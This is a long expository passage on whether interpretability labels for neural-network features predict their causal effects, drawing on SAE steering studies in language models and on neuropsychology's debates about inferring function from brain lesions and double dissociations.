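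The researchers ablated units and measured how much accuracy the network lost. Selective and unselective units were about equally important. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the rank correlation between selectivity and importance was even negative, at −0.428. Early layers accounted for most of this negative correlation, while later layers showed no relationship. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), a review of this work, points out that removing most units had little effect on accuracy.

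Overall accuracy can understate how much a unit matters to one class. If the ten classes are equally common, removing a unit that matters only for cats can lower accuracy by at most ten percentage points, even if the network can't recognize cats without it. Redundancy is another problem, because other units may compensate for the one removed. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) reviews follow-up studies with conflicting results. One confirmed the finding for single units, but its results from removing many units together suggested that selectivity is beneficial. Another found that units selective for the orientation of edges mattered more than unselective ones.

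Leavitt and Morcos therefore changed the training instead of removing units afterwards. They added a term to the loss that penalised class selectivity, so the network had to learn with less of it. They conclude in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) that networks don't need to learn class selectivity, and that learning it sometimes makes them worse. But *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) finds that selective units do matter during the first passes through the training data. A unit's preference may thus help to explain how the network learned its task even if the finished network hardly depends on the unit. The unit would then have a function in the historical sense but little function in the causal sense.

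### Input features and output features

In language models, researchers can measure the two roles of an SAE feature separately. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) first identify the tokens that a feature would promote if its direction acted directly on the output. They multiply the feature's decoder direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into *logits*, the scores from which it computes the probability of each possible next token. The 20 tokens with the highest scores form the feature's list.

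The *input score* is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the feature that are also on this list. For the *output score*, the researchers give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and strongly amplify the feature. They find the token on the list that now ranks highest in the model's prediction and compute

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p,$$

where $r$ is the token's rank, $p$ its probability and $|V|$ the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The output score is $P$ with the feature amplified minus $P$ without. A likely token has a low rank in a vocabulary of many thousands, so the score is close to the increase in its probability.

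A feature in layer 8 of one of the tested models has a list of variants of "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score of nearly zero. Steering with it at moderate strength had no clear effect, and at high strength the model wrote "school" over and over. A feature in layer 22 has a list of variants of "hair", with an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength produced a sentence about a girl with messy hair.

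The "primary" feature does have a causal role. The model continued as though the preceding word had been "primary", so the feature seems to carry information about the current word that later layers use to predict the next one. Its label could be misread as saying that the feature makes the model talk about primary things. The words that activate the "hair" feature are not words for hair, so a label based on them could miss what the feature promotes.

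Arad and colleagues measured 100 features in every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of each network, input scores were high and output scores were close to zero. In the last third this was reversed, and few features scored high on both. Liu and Deng found a similar pattern in Llama by comparing encoder and decoder weights. Features in the middle layers scored low on both measures. They may do intermediate work that neither score captures, because both scores measure how well a feature matches individual tokens.

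Choosing features by their effect on the model's output can improve steering. On AxBench, a test in which a language model rates steered text on a scale from 0 to 2, earlier researchers had reported scores of 0.19 and 0.14 for SAE features at two layers of Gemma-2-9B. After discarding features with output scores below 0.1, Arad and colleagues reached 0.55 and 0.47. Some of the gain came from other differences in their set-up, since their features scored 0.29 and 0.39 without filtering. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07. The filter is itself a small steering experiment, so its success means that one brief intervention provides information about a feature that its activations do not.

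### Descriptions based on effects

If labels based on inputs miss what a feature does, researchers could base them on its effects. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) compare three kinds of evidence to give an explainer model. The first is the usual set of passages that activate the feature. The second is the list of tokens that the decoder direction promotes and suppresses, as in the output score above. For the third, they intervene on the model by amplifying the feature on 32 random prompts and record which tokens' logits change most.

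They then test each description in two ways. The input test is a version of the generation test. A description passes if five new sentences written to fit it activate the feature more, on average, than five neutral ones. For the output test, they steer the model with the feature and, separately, with two random features. A language model has to pick which of the three resulting sets of texts fits the description, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

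Descriptions based on activating passages generally did better on the input test, and those based on effects did better on the output test, often by a wide margin. For SAE features in Gemma-2-2B, descriptions based on activating passages passed the output test 49% of the time, compared with 55–57% for the two kinds based on effects. So the usual descriptions carry some information about effects, and the effect-based ones carry only somewhat more in this case. Combining all three sources gave the best results on both tests, except that a method tuned to describe activating inputs remained slightly ahead on the input test.

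One example shows why it helps to look at both what activates a feature and what amplifying it does. The feature is active mainly on sentences about business and financial competition, and amplifying it promotes the concept of war. Either observation alone would be misleading. Together they suggest that the feature helps the model produce expressions like "trade war" and "bidding war".

Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) also go beyond activations in *Circuit Insights*. One of their methods traces which earlier words and features activated a feature and which later tokens it helped produce, then shows the explainer model only those parts of the text. The other derives descriptions directly from the weights. It can check candidate input tokens by running them through the model, but it has no comparable check for output tokens, which they warn may be noisy. A description based on the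 weights leading out of a feature is closer to its causal role than one based on its top passages, but it is still a prediction about what an intervention would do.

### Do better labels give better control?

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested quantitatively whether ordinary feature labels predict the effects of steering. It steered each of 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and political views while the model answered multiple-choice questions. Some effects matched the labels. For instance, turning up a feature for anti-abortion views increased the model's choice of anti-abortion answers by 50%.

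Other effects were surprising. As the researchers turned up the "Gender bias awareness" feature, which is active on discussions of gender bias, the model's gender bias score rose by 10%. Its age bias score rose by 13%, although the feature isn't necessarily active when the text is about age. The anti-abortion feature increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration changed them by only 3.9%. The researchers note that their labels describe the topic of a text but not the direction of the feature's effect. A feature active on discussions of bias could make the model more biased, more careful, or more inclined to mention the subject. The researchers studied only 29 of millions of features. Their preliminary experiments suggested that prompts can have similar side effects, so the unexpected changes may reflect links between topics in the model as a whole more than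 any defect of these features.

*From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested for side effects under more controlled conditions, using generated sentences that varied in voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. By correlational measures, most SAE features tracked at most one of these, but steering with one feature often changed several. The change in the intended property, divided by the summed changes in the unrelated ones, averaged between about 0.25 and 0.35 in most settings. Because that sum covers seven to nine other values, such as "past tense" or "science", the intended property typically changed roughly twice as much as an average unrelated one. Steering had roughly the intended effect, but the features were far less specific than their activations suggested.

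Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested whether SAEs with better labels overall also steer better. They trained 90 SAEs, one for each combination of three language models, five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity. For each SAE, they computed an average label score from a detection test and an average steering score from a language model's ratings. The language model rated the steered text for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. They compared the two rankings with Kendall's rank coefficient. Ignoring ties, this is the share of pairs in which the SAE with better labels also steers better, minus the share in which it steers worse.

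The coefficient was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. The SAE with better labels also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The relationship was clearest among the sparsest SAEs, with about 50 active features per token, where the coefficient was 0.54. At the two least sparse levels it was slightly negative, but not distinguishable from zero. The association disappeared when the researchers kept only the features that, when amplified, most changed the model's confidence in its next token. Some weakening is to be expected, because removing features that do nothing also removes one way SAEs differ. But among features with a strong effect, the label score no longer helps to choose between SAEs.

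This comparison concerns whole SAEs, so it doesn't directly measure whether an individual feature with a good label steers well. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested the common practice of selecting individual features whose activations correlate best with a target behaviour. Across several tasks and steering methods, these features were not the most effective set.

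### One feature, many effects

Even a better experiment might not reveal a single causal role for a feature. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) asked whether removing the same feature has the same effect in different contexts. They studied three SAEs of different designs, each with about 65,000 features, all trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

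For each context $c$ in which feature $j$ is active, they run the rest of the model twice. One run starts from the SAE's full reconstruction of the activation, $\bar h^{(c)}$, and the other from the same reconstruction without feature $j$, $\hat h_{j}^{(c)}$. If $\phi^{(c)}$ is the function that the remaining layers compute in that context, the effect of removing the feature is

$$\Delta_j^{(c)} = \phi^{(c)}\!\left(\hat h_{j}^{(c)}\right) - \phi^{(c)}\!\left(\bar h^{(c)}\right).$$

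This is a list of the changes in logit for every token in the vocabulary. Both runs use the SAE's reconstruction, so its errors don't count as part of the feature's effect. At layer 12, removing the feature always subtracts a multiple of the same decoder direction. But later layers combine this change with everything else in the context, so its direction at the output may be quite different from one context to another.

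The researchers collected up to 64 of these effects per feature and scaled each to length 1, leaving only its direction. They averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs and counted a feature as having a single consistent direction if the average was at least 0.8. For features below 0.8, they tested for other patterns: effects along one line but with opposite signs, a few distinct clusters of directions, or effects confined to a handful of dimensions. They classed the remaining features as diffuse or left them unclassified.

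They expected the answer to depend on the feature's function. A *value-like* feature is tied to fixed information, such as the fact that Paris is in France. A *pointer-like* feature helps perform an operation on whatever the context supplies, such as copying a word that appeared earlier. Suppose that removing a copying feature lowers the logit of "apple" by 2 in one prompt and the logit of "car" by 2 in another. The effects on these two tokens' logits are $(-2, 0)$ and $(0, -2)$, which have a cosine similarity of 0 even though the feature helped perform the same operation in both prompts.

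To find value-like features, the researchers searched for a set of features whose values can be swapped between prompts to change a city's country, so that the model answers "Japan" for Paris. For pointer-like features, they took those active on at least 90% of examples in tasks such as copying a random sequence or applying a made-up rule from the prompt. They also included a translation task, which mixes the two kinds of work.

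Being active on nearly every example is only correlational evidence, so Hoang and colleagues tested whether the model's accuracy depended on the pointer-like features. For each task and SAE, they ablated all the selected features together, then did the same with 20 random sets of the same size, matched for how often and how strongly their features are active. Ablating the selected set reduced accuracy more in all 12 cases. In one task, the model had to give the label that the prompt assigned to certain trigger words. Ablating the nine selected features cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating the matched random sets left it at 93.6% on average. In the weakest case, accuracy was 95.7% without the selected features and 98.3% without the random ones. These controls show that the sets as a whole contribute to the tasks, but not that every feature in them does, and they don't test whether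 a feature's effects are consistent.

The table below adds up the results for the three SAEs. If the researchers selected a pointer-like feature in more than one task, it counts once for each of those tasks.

| Pattern of effects | Pointer-like | Value-like |
|---|---|---|
| One consistent direction | 3 | 25 |
| Confined to a few dimensions | 3 | 2,032 |
| One line with opposite signs, or several clusters | 0 | 26 |
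| Diffuse | 74 | 2,589 |
| No pattern assigned | 159 | 5,960 |
| Too few measurable effects to test | 0 | 8,750 |
| Total | 239 | 19,382 |

Only 25 of the 10,632 value-like features with enough data, or about 0.2%, had effects in one consistent direction. About 19% had effects confined to a few dimensions, compared with about 1% of pointer-like features, which supports distinguishing the two kinds. But value-like features were no more likely than pointer-like ones to have a single direction. Even a feature for one fixed fact may have different effects in different contexts. For example, removing a feature for France might raise the logits of other countries in one sentence and of another language in the next.

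The cut-off of 0.8 is strict. If each of a feature's effects has a cosine similarity of 0.7 with some shared direction and otherwise varies at random, the average similarity between pairs is only about 0.5, so the feature fails the test even though its effects have a good deal in common. The study also covers only one layer of one two-billion-parameter model, and more than half of the testable features in each group received no classification. The search for value-like features selected 12,900 features from one SAE for the countries of cities alone, and many of these features are probably only loosely related to the subject. The proportions may differ in larger models or other layers. Within these limits, the results are evidence that a label and one successful steering experiment don't settle a feature's causal role, because the feature may have a different effect in another context.

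### When detection and effect agree

Detection and effect sometimes match, as they did for the code error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. A study by Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, offers a broader test. They trained a planner that takes an image from a front camera, the car's recent motion and the intended route, and chooses one of 50 possible paths. They then trained an SAE with 384 features on the last internal state before the planner generates these paths.

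To measure what the features detect, the researchers used an image-editing model to turn green lights red or add a stop sign or a pedestrian. This is stronger evidence than a list of top examples because all inputs other than the image stayed the same. In a separate experiment, they amplified features one at a time and measured the change in braking. If a feature's effect on braking matches what it detects, amplifying a feature that becomes more active when the light turns red should make the car brake harder.

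Among the features that responded most to the edits, the signs of the visual response and the effect on braking matched in 61% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. The correlation between the two was 0.172, so a feature's visual response accounts for about 3% of the variation in its effect. The alignment was weak but, as the researchers report, consistently positive across all three kinds of edit. They acknowledge that some features respond to the scene without a clear corresponding effect on braking.

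Another comparison in the same study found closer agreement. For 270 features, the researchers measured the correlation between a feature's activation and the planner's behaviour on unedited scenes, and compared it with the effect of amplifying the feature. Across features, these two quantities had a correlation of 0.686 for how far the car moves sideways, 0.434 for braking and −0.289 for the curvature of the path. The researchers attributed the curvature result to the numerical sensitivity of that measure. A few features with large effects probably account for much of the correlation for sideways movement, since the rank correlation was only 0.349 and 59.7% of signs matched. Still, a feature's association with braking seems to be a better guide to its effect on braking than its response to red lights and stop signs is, although Unit A shows that such an association can also mislead.

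These results suggest that a label should be a reasonable guide to causal role when the task ties what the model detects to a particular response. A driver who sees a red light nearly always has to brake, so a feature for red lights has an obvious function. A language model that reads about a lie may summarise it, condemn it, continue the story or change the subject, so we can infer little about a feature's effect from knowing that it detects lies. The label and the effect should also be more likely to agree when few layers remain between the feature and the output, as in the planner, because other parts of the network have fewer opportunities to redirect the effect. That is not sufficient, however, since the "hair" feature was also in a late layer and its activating words didn't match its effect.

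Researchers can also try to predict a feature's behaviour from other measurements. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) steered with 300 features in each of four language models and recorded how consistent each feature's effect was across contexts and how much it disturbed other features. A simple regression partly predicted both properties from statistics that require no intervention, such as how close the feature's direction is to those of other features, how often it is active together with them, and which tokens it promotes directly. These predictions were better than ones based only on how often or how strongly the feature is active. But the most useful statistic differed between models, and the predictions were weaker for Gemma-2-2B than for the other three. Fitting the regression also required steering with hundreds of features.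 Such predictions can reduce the number of interventions needed, but researchers still have to run enough in each new model to know which statistics to trust.

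## How neuropsychology argues from brain damage to function

Neuroscientists had to distinguish what a neuron detects from what effect it has long before language models existed. They can record what a neuron responds to, and they can study what people and animals can no longer do after part of the brain stops working. They have argued since at least 1930 about how to infer function from such damage. A recent dispute over one small area of the monkey brain shows that recordings and damage can suggest different conclusions, and that evidence from damage can also be misleading.

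### An area that tracks decisions

In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) trained macaques to watch a moving pattern for about a second, judge its overall direction and answer by looking at one of two targets. They recorded from the middle temporal area (MT), where neurons respond to visual motion, and the lateral intraparietal area (LIP). LIP activity ramps up or down while the monkey watches, and faster when the motion is stronger, as a running total of the evidence would.

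Activity in LIP also predicted the monkeys' choices better than activity in MT did. *Choice probability* measures how well a neuron's activity predicts the choice when the stimulus stays the same, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It averaged 0.54 in MT and 0.70 in LIP.

The researchers then injected muscimol, a drug that silences nearby neurons, at the places where they had found the most typical responses. Silencing part of MT reduced the monkeys' sensitivity to the direction of motion by 68.5%, while silencing part of LIP reduced it by 3.7% over 21 sessions, a change that could easily be due to chance. The researchers used electrodes next to the needle to confirm that the LIP neurons had gone quiet. In a different task, the monkeys could look at either of two remembered targets. After the LIP injections, they less often chose the target on the side opposite the injection, which is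 the side of the visual field that half of the brain mainly deals with.

So the area with the stronger correlation had no measurable effect on the decisions it predicted. Katz and colleagues conclude that LIP's signals do not appear to be critical for computing these decisions, and may come from feedback or long training. They looked for signs that other areas had taken over, such as a gradual recovery during a session, and found none. But they left open the possibility that LIP contributes and is unnecessary only because other areas do the same work.

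Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, did find an effect. They silenced about one and a half times as much tissue, in one hemisphere of each of four monkeys, and looked separately at the first hundred trials afterwards. All four monkeys were biased against the target on the affected side. In sessions with a clear initial bias, they were right only about 60% of the time when that target was correct, and 80–100% of the time when the other was. The bias then faded and was almost gone by the five-hundredth trial, although the neurons were still silent. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, it also weakened from one session to the next.

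Averaging over a whole session could hide most of such an effect. Jeurissen and colleagues also suspect that the earlier study silenced only a fraction of the relevant neurons, and that its conspicuous display gave the monkeys little reason to add up evidence over time. In their own study, silencing LIP mostly shifted the monkeys' preference between the targets, while its effect on their sensitivity to the evidence differed from animal to animal. The study therefore shows that LIP contributes to the choice, but not that it computes the running total, as the recordings might suggest. The researchers reply that a bias is to be expected, because the LIP in the other hemisphere still carries evidence for and against both targets.

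Which part of LIP is silenced may also matter. Katz and colleagues silenced the part that covers one of the targets, and they noted that nobody had yet silenced the part that covers the moving pattern. *Effector-dependent neural representations of perceptual decisions independent of motor actions* reviews later inactivation experiments by Freedman and colleagues, which point to a causal role for LIP in evaluating the stimulus itself.

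Jeurissen and colleagues sum up the problem with null results as "causation does not imply necessity". They also point to the opposite problem, that silencing one area may cost an animal an ability because a distant area no longer works properly. In that case, the silenced area need not perform the function itself.

### Lashley's rats and Teuber's argument

A *lesion* is damage to part of the brain, whether from a stroke, a bullet or surgery. The psychologist Karl Lashley reported in 1930 that lesions he made in the brains of rats affected two learned habits differently. Rats lost the habit of telling bright from dark only when one visual area was damaged, but they lost the habit of running a maze after damage to that area or to any other of the same size. Losing more than 15% of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, seriously disturbed the habit of running a complex maze, while rats that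 lost up to 50% kept the habit of running a simpler one.

A lesion can therefore abolish an ability because of its location or its size. Hans-Lukas Teuber took up this problem in 1955, and the philosopher Martin Davies reconstructs his argument in detail in *Double Dissociation* (2010). Teuber started from the observation that damage to both temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, makes it hard to tell visual patterns apart. He wanted to know whether other areas were involved in this ability, and whether the temporal lobes were involved in anything else.

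Suppose a patient with damaged temporal lobes has trouble telling objects apart by sight but can still do so by touch. Neuropsychologists call this a *dissociation*, meaning that the damage impairs one task and spares another. Teuber argued that this doesn't show that the temporal lobes are specifically visual, because telling objects apart by sight might be more vulnerable to damage than telling them apart by touch, as the complex maze was more vulnerable than the simple one. To rule this out, he asked for a second patient, with damage somewhere else, whose touch was impaired and whose vision was spared. The two patients together form a *double dissociation*.

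Patient A, with damage at one site, fails the visual task and passes the touch task, so vision seems to depend on that site. Patient B, with damage at a second site, passes the visual task but fails the touch task. Patient B's failure shows that brain damage can impair performance on the touch task, so patient A's success at it suggests that touch doesn't depend on the first site. By the same reasoning, touch seems to depend on the second site, and vision does not seem to.

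*Motor role of parietal cortex in a monkey model* reports, for example, that silencing the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) biased choices that monkeys made with their eyes, while silencing a neighbouring area, the parietal reach region, biased choices they made with their arms. The researchers concluded that the brain uses separate circuits to choose targets for eye and arm movements. Christopoulos, Kagan and Andersen (2018) put it a little more cautiously in their title, *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions*.

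Teuber wrote that "conclusive proof" requires a double dissociation. But Lawrence Weiskrantz, whom Davies quotes, argued in 1968 that a double dissociation was logically insufficient. In 1989 he called the inference "a pragmatic argument, but no less valuable for that".

### When one task is simply harder

Tim Shallice gives an example of how a single dissociation can mislead. A patient can read common words but not rare ones. Rare words are harder to read, so this pattern does not show that the brain has separate systems for common and rare words. Shallice calls such a pattern a *resource artefact*. One system does both jobs, and damage that reduces its resources impairs the harder job more.

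Two opposite dissociations don't automatically solve this problem, because a single system could perform both tasks. As damage increases, scores on Task I might hold up at first and then collapse, while scores on Task II fall steadily.

| | Share of the system lost | Task I | Task II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy person | 0% | 100 | 100 |
| Patient A | 30% | 95 | 70 |
| Patient B | 80% | 5 | 20 |

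Patients A and B differ only in how much damage they have, and patient B, who has more, is worse at everything. Their results still look like a double dissociation, because patient A does much better on Task I than on Task II, while patient B does better on Task II than on Task I.

Shallice therefore requires the patients' scores to cross, with patient A doing better than patient B on Task I and worse on Task II. One system with one kind of resource can't produce this pattern. Let $p_1(d)$ and $p_2(d)$ be the scores on the two tasks after damage $d$, and suppose that neither score ever rises with damage. If $p_1(d_A) > p_1(d_B)$, patient A must have less damage, $d_A < d_B$. But then $p_2(d_A) \geq p_2(d_B)$, so patient B cannot do better on Task II.

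A crossing therefore excludes every explanation in which patients differ only in how much of a single resource they have left. It doesn't exclude a system in which both tasks use the same two resources in different amounts. Suppose Task I needs 80% of resource 1 and 30% of resource 2, and Task II needs 30% of resource 1 and 80% of resource 2. A patient who has lost only half of resource 1 fails Task I and passes Task II. A patient who has lost only half of resource 2 does the reverse, so the scores cross.

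### From damaged brains to the structure of the mind

Teuber wanted to know where the brain performs a function. From the 1960s, researchers in *cognitive neuropsychology* used brain damage to find out what components the mind has, wherever they might be. Their definition of a double dissociation drops Teuber's requirement that the two lesions be in different places.

Two patients with memory problems show how productive this could be. In the 1960s, the dominant model held that new memories reach long-term memory only by passing through short-term memory. Patient HM fitted this model because, after an operation that removed tissue on both sides of his brain, he could repeat six digits in order but could not commit new events to long-term memory. But patient KF, who could repeat only the first of two digits after a head injury, learned and retained new material normally. Shallice recalls calling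 the case "theoretically impossible" when he first heard of it. Researchers then moved towards models in which information can reach long-term memory without passing through the short-term store for spoken material.

KF mattered more to this change than the pair did. If long-term learning needs everything short-term memory needs and more, losing short-term memory must harm learning, however easy or hard the tests are. A single patient who has lost short-term memory but still learns normally is therefore evidence against the model.

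Researchers need some assumptions to draw conclusions about the normal mind from patients with brain damage. Davies sets out three, drawing mainly on Max Coltheart and Alfonso Caramazza. *Modularity* says that the mind consists of somewhat independent components. *Subtractivity*, which Caramazza calls transparency, says that damage can remove or impair components and the connections between them but cannot add new ones, so the remaining ones work as before as far as the damage allows. *Universality* says that all healthy people have the same components. Without it, different patients could not provide evidence about the same system.

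Researchers have worked out these ideas most fully for reading aloud. On the *dual-route* model, readers have one route that looks up whole words and another that converts letters into sounds by rule. Both routes can pronounce "mint", but only the look-up route gets "pint" right, because the rules would make it rhyme with "mint". A made-up word such as "slint" has no entry to look up, so readers need the rules to pronounce it. Damage to the look-up route should therefore leave a person reading "slint" correctly and "pint" wrongly, and damage to the rule-based route should do the opposite. Neurologists have seen both conditions, which they call surface dyslexia and phonological dyslexia respectively.

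### Double dissociations without separate systems

In *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (2003), the psychologist Nick Chater imagines trying to work out how digestion is organised without knowing any anatomy. One person is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another is allergic to peanuts but can eat prawns. We might wrongly infer that people have separate systems for digesting prawns and peanuts, when almost everything involved is the same except for some subtle chemistry.

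The two processes in the example do differ, but the example undermines the inference about how large the difference is. Two tasks may share all but a tiny fraction of their machinery, and damage to the two unshared parts will still produce an extreme double dissociation.

Chater gives an example without even the tiny specialised parts. One athlete has blisters from throwing the javelin and another has blisters from putting the shot. Each can still do the other's event, because the two events press on different parts of the hand. Both events use the whole hand, but to different degrees, as with the two resources above.

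Researchers have reproduced this situation in simulated networks. David Plaut trained a network to get from a word's spelling to its meaning, then removed some of its connections. According to Davies, removing 20% of the connections leading from the spelling units badly impaired the reading of abstract words and largely spared concrete ones. Removing 70% of the connections in a later "clean-up" loop impaired concrete words more than abstract ones. Yet the network used all its connections for both kinds of word and had no part dedicated to either.

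This happens because the first set of connections produces a rough version of a word's meaning and the second set, the loop, refines it. Concrete words have more features of meaning, and these features tend to occur together, so training makes the loop especially good at pulling a rough version towards the right concrete word. As long as the loop works, the network can reach the right meaning of a concrete word even from a poor first version. Damage to the loop removes the correction that concrete words depended on.

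Christopher Kello and colleagues produced a double dissociation by changing a single number. They trained a network on regular and exceptional items with the *input gain*, a multiplier on the signals entering its middle layer, set to 1. After training, the network did better on new items than on exceptions when they lowered the gain, and better on exceptions than on new items when they raised it. Shallice's argument does not apply here because the damage can shift the gain in either direction, rather than only reducing some resource.

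Results like these leave open how often an undivided network would produce a double dissociation if nobody arranged the damage. In a 1995 study, John Bullinaria and Nick Chater damaged small networks and considered how the results would scale up. They found that double dissociations could appear when a network was so small that individual units did a large share of the processing. In networks that spread the processing more widely, damage produced only a single dissociation, with regular items surviving better than exceptions. On this evidence, separate systems are still a good explanation when exceptions survive and regular items do not.

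Kim Plunkett and Stephan Bandelow later measured how often each pattern of impairment occurred in one network. They trained it to form English plurals and past tenses, then made 13,720 damaged copies, each missing a random 1% of its connections. By their strictest definition, a task was intact at 95% or more of the undamaged network's performance and impaired at 50% or less. In 126 copies, regular verbs were intact and irregular ones impaired, while one copy showed the reverse. So one undivided network can produce both halves of a double dissociation, but in this network one half was more than a hundred times as common as the other.

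Shallice notes that a patient with a blind spot 9 degrees from the centre of gaze and another with a blind spot at 15 degrees form a perfect double dissociation. But the cells responsible for the two positions do the same job at neighbouring points of one continuous map, so it would be odd to call them separate modules.

### What the undamaged parts do next

Like modularity, the premise that undamaged components go on working as they did before is disputed. Farah (1994) calls this the *locality assumption* and argues against it in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*. If parts of the brain constantly influence each other, damage to one will change what the others do, so a patient's remaining behaviour is not simply the normal output minus the damaged part's contribution.

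One of Farah's examples concerns patients who have lost much of their knowledge of living things but retained their knowledge of objects such as tools. The obvious inference is that the brain stores knowledge of animals and plants separately. In *A computational model of semantic memory impairment*, Farah and McClelland tested an alternative with a network that separates knowledge of how things look from knowledge of what they are for. People's knowledge of living things depends more on appearance. Damage to the visual part of the network therefore mainly impaired knowledge of living things, and damage to the functional part mainly impaired knowledge of nonliving things. The network produced a double dissociation between the two categories although it had no component for either.

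The same network explains a finding that had seemed to contradict any division by kind of information. Patients who have trouble with living things can also have trouble saying what those things do or are used for, even though that knowledge isn't visual. In the network, the functional units depend on support from the visual units. Damage to the visual units removes most of that support for living things, so the functional units fail too, even though they are intact. Someone who assumed locality would have concluded that the functional units were damaged.

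Farah makes a similar argument about faces. Some patients cannot say whose face they are looking at, yet do better on indirect tests than they could if they recognised nothing. Farah, O'Reilly and Vecera (1993), in *Dissociated overt and covert recognition as an emergent property*, damaged the visual part of a simple face recognition network and found this kind of hidden recognition in three tasks. The network had no separate component for awareness, so the pattern need not mean that recognition is intact and has only lost its connection to awareness.

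These simulations show that non-local explanations are possible, and Farah argues that they are more plausible than local ones in her three cases. A reader can accept the simulations without accepting her general picture of the mind. *Local representations without the locality assumption* (1994), a commentary on her article, points out that many neuropsychologists had already stopped assuming locality without adopting networks that spread every piece of knowledge over many units.

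There is also direct evidence from monkeys. *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* describes two studies that scanned the brain while LIP was silenced. In one, activity rose in several areas of both hemispheres on trials when the monkeys managed to choose the target on the affected side. In the other, silencing LIP led to fast and widespread changes, mostly increases, in areas connected with attention. Other areas may also influence LIP. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* reports that silencing the superior colliculus, a deeper area that exchanges signals with LIP, slightly slowed the build-up of activity in LIP.

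Subtractivity may still hold, because it is a weaker assumption than locality. Davies notes that a patient who works around a problem may just be using existing components in a new way. But even then, the inference from dissociations can fail, as another of Chater's examples shows. Writing on a blackboard and picking fruit both normally involve standing up and using the right hand. Someone who injures the right hand can no longer write legibly but can pick fruit with the left. Someone who injures a leg can write sitting down but can't pick fruit from a tree. This clean double dissociation comes entirely from differences in the available backup strategies, since both tasks normally rely on the legs and the right hand to the same extent.

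Jeurissen and colleagues' monkeys had something like a backup strategy for the decision task. When the researchers offered two of them a treat on each side at the end of a session, the monkeys still strongly preferred the one on the unaffected side, even though their bias in the trained task had faded. Someone who tested only at that point would have found a dissociation between picking a treat and judging a stimulus, and might have concluded that LIP serves the first but not the second. That would have been wrong, because the monkeys were also biased in the trained task during the first hundred trials.

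Universality is the hardest of the three assumptions to test, because researchers rarely have measurements of a patient's abilities from before the injury. The dispute over reading shows why this matters. Plaut and colleagues developed a rival to the dual-route model in which one pathway goes from spelling to sound through meaning and another goes directly. On this account, surface dyslexia results from damage to the pathway through meaning. But some patients have lost much of their knowledge of word meanings and still pronounce words like "pint" correctly. Plaut answers that healthy readers divide the work between the two pathways differently, and that these patients had learned to read nearly everything directly.

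Everyone still has both pathways on this account, so universality literally holds, but the assumption becomes much less useful. If the division of labour can vary freely, the same lesion can cause surface dyslexia in one reader and no impairment in another. Coltheart objects that the explanation is circular, because the only evidence for a patient's earlier division of labour is the reading pattern it is meant to explain.

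### A chip whose workings are known

Neuroscientists have no full account of the brain to check their conclusions against. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore applied the methods of neuroscience to a device that engineers understand completely, the processor of an early Atari games console. It has 3,510 transistors, and a simulation reproduces the state of each one. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the processor's behaviours.

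The researchers removed transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start each of three games. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the few hundred that remained were needed for only one game. These transistors belong to circuits for simple operations such as adding two digits, and no part of the chip is specialised for a game. Jonas and Kording therefore call it "grossly misleading" to infer from the results that the chip has Donkey Kong transistors or Space Invaders transistors.

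A transistor needed only for Donkey Kong and another needed only for Space Invaders form a double dissociation that fully meets Teuber's requirements. Removing either one disables one game completely and leaves the other intact, and the two lesions are in different, precisely known places. The chip also satisfies the three assumptions better than any brain could. It has real modules, such as registers and an arithmetic unit. Removing a transistor adds nothing, the simulated chip cannot learn or reorganise itself, and every copy is identical.

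The inference still fails, even though its premises are true. They do support a more modest conclusion, that the two games don't depend on exactly the same transistors. The mistake is to go from "Donkey Kong needs this part" to "this part is for Donkey Kong". Presumably a game can need a transistor just because its program uses a certain operation while starting up, and a fourth game might need the same transistor for the same reason. The experimenters chose to sort the chip's behavior by game, but its parts don't correspond to games. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single mathematical operation.

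Recordings from the chip were also misleading. Some transistors switched at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel displayed, much as a neuron in the visual system might respond to light. The researchers knew that the five transistors they used as examples had no direct role in setting that brightness.

The chip is a harsh test in some respects. Nearly half of its transistors are each essential to all three games, whereas the brain tolerates the loss of many single neurons. The experiment also tested only whether each game would start. Lesions of larger parts may give more sensible results. In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, an imaginary neuropsychologist examines a hundred computers that have been hit with a hammer and finds that the few with only display problems all have damaged video cards. The conclusion that the video card is necessary for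 the display is true and useful for repairs. The method works here because "showing a picture" happens to be a fair description of what the card is for. But it doesn't explain how the card works, and Jonas and Kording say much the same about removing the console's entire graphics chip.

### Evidence without a rule

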